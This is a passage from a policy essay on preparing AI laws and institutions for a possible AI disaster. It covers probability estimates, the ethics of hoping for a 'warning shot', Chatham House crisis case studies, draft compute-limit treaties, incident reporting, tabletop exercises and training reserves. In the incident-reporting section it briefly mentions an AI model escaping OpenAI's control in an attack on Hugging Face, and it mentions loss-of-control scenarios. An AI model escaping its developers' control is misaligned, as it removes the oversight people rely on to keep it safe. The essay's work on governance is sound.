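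The model leaves out repeated incidents. If there were the same 0.6 chance of three incidents instead of one, each with an independent 0.15 chance of producing a law that fits, the total chance of such a law would be about 0.23, almost as high as with the better response. But the outcomes would probably not be independent. Party leaders who blocked a bill after the first incident might well block it again after the second. Congress could also believe it had dealt with the problem if it passed a poor law after the first.

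The estimate also leaves out the chance of legislation without a shock. If ordinary politics still has a 0.1 chance of producing a law that fits whenever the route through an incident fails, the total rises from 0.09 to about 0.18. Much of the existing law in Europe and the American states grew out of ordinary legislation, so this omission could easily matter more than the choice between 0.3 and 0.5 for any one step.

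Other omissions make the result too high. A law has to pass and take effect in time, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If a suitable law had a 0.7 chance of taking effect soon enough, the result would fall from 0.09 to about 0.06. The model also omits laws that make matters worse, for example by pushing development into secret military projects.

Finally, 0.09 is not humanity's chance of survival, because in many futures no irreversible harm would occur even without a law. Developers might learn to control their systems, or the danger might turn out to be smaller than people feared. In the discussion under the 2019 essay, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

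### Is it wrong to hope for a warning shot?

Some people in AI safety say openly that they hope for a warning shot. Others find this appalling because, in the narrow sense of the term, it means hoping that people will die so that politicians will listen.

The best defence of hoping for a warning shot is that a limited disaster would be better than human extinction. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* expresses sympathy for people who hope that a badly made AI will kill ten million people instead of everyone, because the survivors might get a second chance. That preference would be hard to criticise if those were the only two possibilities, but there are others. The smaller disaster would certainly kill people, while its benefit is doubtful for the reasons above.

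If fixing small failures makes a warning shot less likely, as Christiano suggested, someone hoping for one also has a reason to leave small failures alone. A safety researcher who did that would be risking the lives of people who had not agreed to it, for a political benefit that might never come. It would also let opponents fairly say that the field wanted people to get hurt.

Hoping for a warning shot is also somewhat condescending, because it assumes that the public cannot understand a danger until it has killed somebody. Many people have not heard the argument for AI safety, or have heard it only from people they distrust.

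There is nothing wrong with hoping that if an AI system is going to fail, it fails early, in front of witnesses and without hurting anyone. It also makes sense to want companies to publish near-misses, which gives people much of the same information without any victims. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the danger is about as great as it could be, still advise against "praying for a minor catastrophe that wakes people up".

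## What preparation makes reform after a shock effective?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) asked what governments should prepare in case of an AI disaster. They think countries are unlikely to agree on binding international rules in ordinary times, because the United States and China both put national advantage first. So they looked at three past crises to see what had helped governments respond well.

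### Three crises and a treaty amendment

| Crisis | What existed before | What came afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 and a forum of financial regulators | A Financial Stability Board to replace the forum, the Basel III capital rules and the American Dodd-Frank Act |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | A new British cyber agency and informal networks of experts | A more centralised British response, but little international change |
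| COVID-19, 2019–22 | The World Health Organization, without powers of enforcement | A Pandemic Agreement whose key commitments are missing or non-binding |

In 2008 banks were failing in every large economy at once, so governments had similar reasons to cooperate. Central banks already had the legal powers, staff and data to lend within days, and later reforms built on these. Regulators now score the world's largest banks, and those that score above a threshold must hold extra capital and accept closer supervision. Chatham House counts this case as a success, though it notes that people still dispute how well the rescue worked and that poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

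WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, and it disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public health services. Some trusts switched off their systems because central advice came too late. Security companies and the new agency informally shared what they knew, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw WannaCry exploited two months earlier, so routine updates would have helped more than any crisis plan.

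Chatham House uses COVID-19 as a cautionary example. Countries disagreed about where the virus came from, which experts to believe and who should get vaccines first, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate. Chatham House concludes from the three cases that reform after a crisis works best when governments can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring systems.

That is plausible, but three cases are too few to establish it, and Chatham House chose them partly because the responses differed. Chatham House lists four conditions behind the response to the financial crisis: harm to every major power, existing institutions, agreement about the cause, and concentrated authority. All four were present in 2008 and mostly missing in 2020, so the comparison can't show which ones mattered. Most of the regulators who responded in 2008 had also missed the danger beforehand.

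It is easy to call an institution weak after it has failed, so institutional strength would be a more convincing explanation if people could measure it beforehand. One attempt, the Global Health Security Index, ranked the United States first and Britain second in the world for pandemic preparedness in October 2019, but both then had high Covid-19 death rates for rich countries.

Chatham House's best example of a prepared text is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons. Manufacturers had adopted these chemicals for refrigerators and air conditioners because they do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. According to Chatham House, a full American-led draft was ready years before it had political support, and informal talks let countries try out ideas without committing themselves.

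No sudden disaster came before Kigali, however. Countries had been proposing amendments since 2009, and an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents in 2013 helped. The case is good evidence for drafting early, but it is also evidence that countries can agree without a crisis. The negotiators were also amending the Montreal Protocol, which already had a fund and trade rules, whereas AI has no similar treaty to amend.

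### Readiness helps whoever is ready

The USA PATRIOT Act became law on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and only one senator voted against it. gabsherm describes the core of the act as surveillance proposals that had previously lacked political support. Some of the act was relevant to the attacks, because it let intelligence officers and criminal investigators share information more easily. The official commission later found that poor sharing had helped the hijackers escape notice.

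Other parts of the act had much less to do with terrorism. One let federal agents search a home secretly and tell the owner later, a power that Congress had dropped from an earlier bill against methamphetamine. In the year to September 2013, federal courts received 11,129 requests for such searches or extensions of them. Only 51 concerned terrorism, and most were for drug cases.

A more careful, narrower bill was also ready. The House Judiciary Committee had written it and approved it unanimously, but just before the House voted, its leaders replaced the bill with a text closer to what the Bush administration wanted. A good proposal was not enough without the support of the people who decided what came to the floor.

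The bank bailout of 2008 had a better result. gabsherm traces its terms to a short proposal to buy banks' bad mortgage assets, which the Treasury had drafted months earlier. In about two weeks, Congress removed a clause from the Treasury's original text that would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions, and added a special inspector general. Congress approved $700 billion on 3 October. Eleven days later the Treasury announced that it would spend $250 billion of this on shares in the banks instead. The prepared remedy was probably the wrong one, but the Treasury could change it because the law let it buy almost any financial instrument if that would help stability.

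### Laws and treaties on the shelf

Plenty of draft policies for AI already exist, including the American frontier AI bills of 2026. The most ambitious is a complete draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely.

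The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those that use more than 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (leading AI chips of 2023 that cost about $30,000 each) outside a monitored site.

A rough calculation shows how these limits fit together. If each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them do 8 × 10¹⁵. Then

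*10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks*

*10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 125 million seconds, or about four years*

So somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could secretly do a small run that needed approval, but a banned run would take years.

The draft's limit on training compute will become outdated quickly. Developers get more out of the same amount of computing every year, so each year's models trained just under the limit will be more capable than the last. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If efficiency doubles each year, 10²⁴ operations would be enough to match it within two years. Somebody has to keep revising the limit, which is why Chatham House wants prepared treaties to fix the main duties but let governments adjust the details.

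Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and include a staged version that starts with smaller steps. Even if a crisis created that will, the two governments would still have to agree on inspections. Having a draft ready saves months of writing, but the governments might still need years to build trust.

### Incident reports and investigators

A government that receives incident reports needs a way to decide which ones are urgent. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria and tests them on ten cases. Under these criteria, five cases needed international coordination, two deserved a warning, and three were discarded, including an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

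Gomez and colleagues took several ideas from other fields. For example, the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox immediately. Under their proposal, an AI incident would similarly be treated as urgent before any harm was confirmed if a model had helped with a chemical or biological weapon, someone had stolen a model, or a developer had lost control of one.

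European financial firms must add together computer failures with the same cause, and the criteria do the same for AI. In one of the ten cases, users of the chatbot Grok made non-consensual sexual images at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A regulator that looked at each image separately might never identify a major incident. The scoring still needs work, though. Gomez and colleagues report that the images were severe enough in total to need coordination but did not reach the required level in any single category of harm.

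The July attack on Hugging Face would presumably have met the loss-of-control condition, but OpenAI noticed the escape too late for any threshold to have stopped it. Developers are usually the first to see signs of an AI incident but, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least reason to report them.

Few countries have done much of this preparation. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), using public information up to the end of August. At most seven of them (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near-misses.

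Someone also has to find out what happened. After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its findings. It cannot make rules, so it has little reason to defend the existing ones. No country seems to have an equivalent body for AI with the power to demand a company's records.

The United States created a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, after the SolarWinds hack. In 2024 the board published a blunt report on security failures at Microsoft. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. President Biden had set up the cyber board by executive order, whereas Congress created the transport board by law, which makes the transport board much harder to abolish. The cyber board also had no power to force companies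 to cooperate. An AI investigator would need to be created by law and have the power to compel cooperation.

### Emergency powers and rehearsals

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls on Anthropic's models because it had nothing more suitable. Chatham House recommends that governments write emergency powers for AI in advance and define the conditions for using them. Officials could then demand data from a company or temporarily restrict a system, and courcould review their actions. The EU is closer to this than most jurisdictions because its AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses serious risks.

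A legal power is of little use to officials who don't know how to use it, but they can't rehearse every possible crisis. Planners tend to prepare for the last shock or the most familiar one. Twelve of America's 15 national planning scenarios after September 11 were about terrorism. Influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, and Britain's plans did not account for a disease that people could spread without symptoms.

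*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests listing what a government must be able to do, such as shutting down a model that is already running, and checking each ability against many imagined crises. Raters judge whether the ability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

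Only 13 of the 65 abilities have been rated so far, and nobody outside the team that rated them has checked the results. According to these ratings, governments could usually improvise just one of the 13. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI, 12 of the 13 were rated indispensable. If each of those 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 worked would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. Coordination between agencies and between countries ranked near the top under most of the goals a government might choose. An inexpensive first step would therefore be to decide now which agency leads in each kind of AI crisis.

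Some officials have started to practise for AI crises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions that RAND Europe, a research institute, ran with partners in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers responding to a simulated wave of cyberattacks. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a company the government had funded. Acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national champion. In the second round, a rival released a similar model that anyone could download, so putting pressure on one company no longer helped.

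The officials spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They had no independent way to check the developer's claims about its model, and no basic survey of which power stations, hospitals and government systems were most exposed. Afterwards they asked for all three to be in place before a real crisis.

RAND has run similar exercises in the United States. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident. An earlier report in the series (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the president's most senior security advisers.

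Exercises like these are good at finding gaps, but governments may not fill them. In 2016 Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which produced 22 lessons. By June 2020, three months into the first lockdown, the government had fully acted on eight of them. RAND Europe could learn more by returning to the three countries after a year to see what they had changed.

Governments also need to decide who will explain a crisis. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the company and state officials gave conflicting accounts. When the governor advised pregnant women and young children to leave the area closest to the plant, about 140,000 people left. The confusion eased once President Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior nuclear regulator, to speak for the federal government.

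In an AI crisis, the official spokesperson would need a short explanation of how the system works, contacts at the companies and the freedom to admit what is still unknown. The European officials thought specific instructions for the people most at risk would help more than a general warning or silence. Chatham House adds that allied governments should jointly investigate and announce the cause. Advocates will also prepare explanations that favour their own proposals, so it would be better if the spokesperson had no bill to promote.

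### Training people before the demand arrives

The crisis plans describe institutions in detail but include much less about where the trained staff would come from. The PSSC physics team started work before Sputnik, which suggests that course materials should be ready before a shock, and in AI safety many already are. Courses for people who will audit companies or work for a regulator seem much scarcer. A funder could test one by teaching it to 20 civil servants, then giving them a model with a hidden flaw and counting how many find it. The materials would need revising at least every year.

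Teachers are harder to find than materials. Suppose a new law creates 500 jobs for evaluators within a year, and each evaluator needs three months of supervised practice in a group of three. Training them would take 42 full-time supervisors who each run four groups a year, or 167 people who each supervise one group. A reserve would be a list of 167 experienced people who had each supervised a group before. Their employers would have agreed to release them, and a funder would have promised to cover their pay.

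No AI safety programme seems to have a reserve like this. Estonia formed something similar for computer security after cyberattacks in 2007, a unit of volunteer specialists, but it trains them more to defend networks than to teach. Many of the best AI supervisors work for the companies the new evaluators would be checking. An evaluator who learned the job from an OpenAI employee should probably evaluate a different company first.

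Formal accreditation is slow, as the chemical engineering reforms after the T2 explosion showed. The National Security Agency has moved more quickly in cybersecurity by recognising, since 1999, colleges whose courses meet its standards, without waiting for a separate degree to exist. AI safety institutes could recognise short courses in evaluation in a similar way, and universities could build them into degrees later. But if an institute approved courses mainly to meet its own hiring needs, graduates might struggle to find work elsewhere.

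Cybersecurity also shows the risk of training people for jobs that may not be there when they graduate. Since 2001 the federal CyberCorps scholarship programme has paid students' costs in return for government work after graduation. In 2025 hiring freezes and staff cuts left many graduates unable to find the required government jobs, and they faced having to repay their scholarships as loans. Much like the physicists who finished their doctorates in 1971, they had done what was expected of them.

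A funder leaving a field would protect students better by tapering its support than by ending it all at once. Suppose it supports 100 new doctoral students a year for five years each, so it has 500 at a time. If it stops taking new students but keeps supporting those already enrolled, its spending falls to 80% of the old level, then 60%, 40% and 20%. Those four years cost as much as two normal years, so a funder with two years' budget in reserve could leave the field and still support every current student for the full five years.

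Tapering funding does not solve the problem if institutions have planned for growth. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, but the budget barely grew after that. Universities had hired researchers and built laboratories as if the increases would continue. By 2006, only about 20% of research grant applications succeeded, down from about 30% three years earlier, although Congress had made no large cut.

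### Haste, capture and fading attention

Legislators in a hurry can add a sunset clause, which gives a law an end date so that a later legislature has to reconsider it. The PATRIOT Act had one for 16 of its provisions, including many of the surveillance powers. In March 2006, when these were due to expire, Congress made 14 permanent and gave the other two new end dates.

The government had been using one of those two provisions to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The public learned the extent of the collection only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked secret documents. An official review board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015, just after the provision had expired. The end date gave critics some leverage, but they could not use it well until they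 knew what the government was doing.

Regular reviews can become a formality too. A 1976 American law requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each national emergency, but Congress held no such vote until 2019. The emergency President Carter declared in 1979 over the hostages in Iran was still in force more than forty years later. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 came up for review every six months, and most of it expired after two years as planned. But ministers had imposed the lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law, which those reviews did not cover.

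End dates can also remove rules that their supporters want to keep. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, partly in response to mass shootings. In 2004 its opponents only had to let the ban expire. For AI, it would make sense to set firm end dates for emergency powers, which officials might abuse, but only review dates for safety duties and regulators, so that they continue if Congress does nothing.

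Capture means that the companies a law is supposed to control end up shaping it for their own benefit. In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were rehearsing for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. They knew regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a catastrophe, and were rushing to educate members of Congress. OpenAI said that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

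gabsherm advises safety advocates to do this, and counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI. Companies know things that legislators need to know, so shutting them out would produce worse laws. A legislature could reduce the companies' advantage by holding hearings on prepared drafts before any crisis, when other people have time to object, and by paying for technical staff who do not depend on company briefings. There is little good evidence on how well these measures work. Industry influence is not always harmful. For example, the nuclear industry's own training body worked fairly well, though with a regulator watching.

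Preparation also has to last through years without a shock. After the attacks of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments $940 million for emergency preparedness in 2002. By 2019 the same programme received $675 million, about half as much after inflation. Nobody decided that pandemics had become less dangerous, but Congress has to renew the budget every year and weighs it against whatever is in the news.

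A regulator with its own income is safer from this. American nuclear companies pay fees that cover most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's costs, and a similar fee on frontier AI developers could pay for testing and investigation. But the companies would then have a reason to lobby for a smaller regulator. Dedicated funding can also lapse. After the Exxon Valdez spill, a tax on oil paid into a fund for future clean-ups. Congress let the tax expire at the end of 1994, and it did not resume until 2006, though the fund had built up enough money to keep operating in between.

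### Prepare for a crisis or push for change now?

Chatham House says that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. If that is right, advocates might do better to work on drafts and exercises than on bills that will fail. But legislators in Europe and in American states passed several of the AI laws now in force without waiting for a disaster. Telling legislators that nothing can pass until a crisis also gives them an excuse not to try.

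Suppose a policy group can spend a year either lobbying, which raises the chance that a good bill passes from 10% to 15%, or preparing, which raises the chance of a good law after a shock from 20% to 35%. If the chance of a shock that leaves time to act is 40%, preparation adds 6 percentage points (0.4 × 15) to the chance of a good law, while lobbying adds 5. Lobbying does better if the chance of such a shock is below one in three. These numbers are invented, and the two kinds of work overlap more than the example suggests, since a bill that fails this year can be used as a draft next year.

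A middle course is for governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology they would need to halt dangerous AI development if they ever decided to. Barnett and Scher (2025) recommend this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They favour an eventual halt, but argue that people who disagree should still want the ability. A coalition might form around that, although companies that fear a halt have good reason to oppose it. Governments would also have to track where the advanced chips are, which would itself be a large political fight.

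Many of the industry insiders who spoke to Curi expected a major incident within six to twelve months. They may be wrong, but their forecast raises the question of how much anyone could finish in that time.

| Preparation | Rough time needed | New law needed first? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a lead agency and a spokesperson | Weeks | Usually not |
| An exercise for ministers | A few months | No |
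| A draft bill or treaty | Months, then regular updates | No |
| An investigator who can demand records | A year or more | Yes |
| Emergency powers with court review | A year or more | In most countries |
| New accreditation criteria | Two to four years | No |
| More experienced supervisors | Three years or more | No |

The times are rough guesses from the cases in this and earlier sections. Advocates who expect a shock soon should finish the inexpensive items and push hardest to get an investigator and limited emergency powers into law, because a draft bill gives nobody authority when the shock comes. Training more supervisors would probably come too late. It is still worth starting now, because it takes the longest and would be useful even if Congress passed a frontier AI law next month and no disaster happened.
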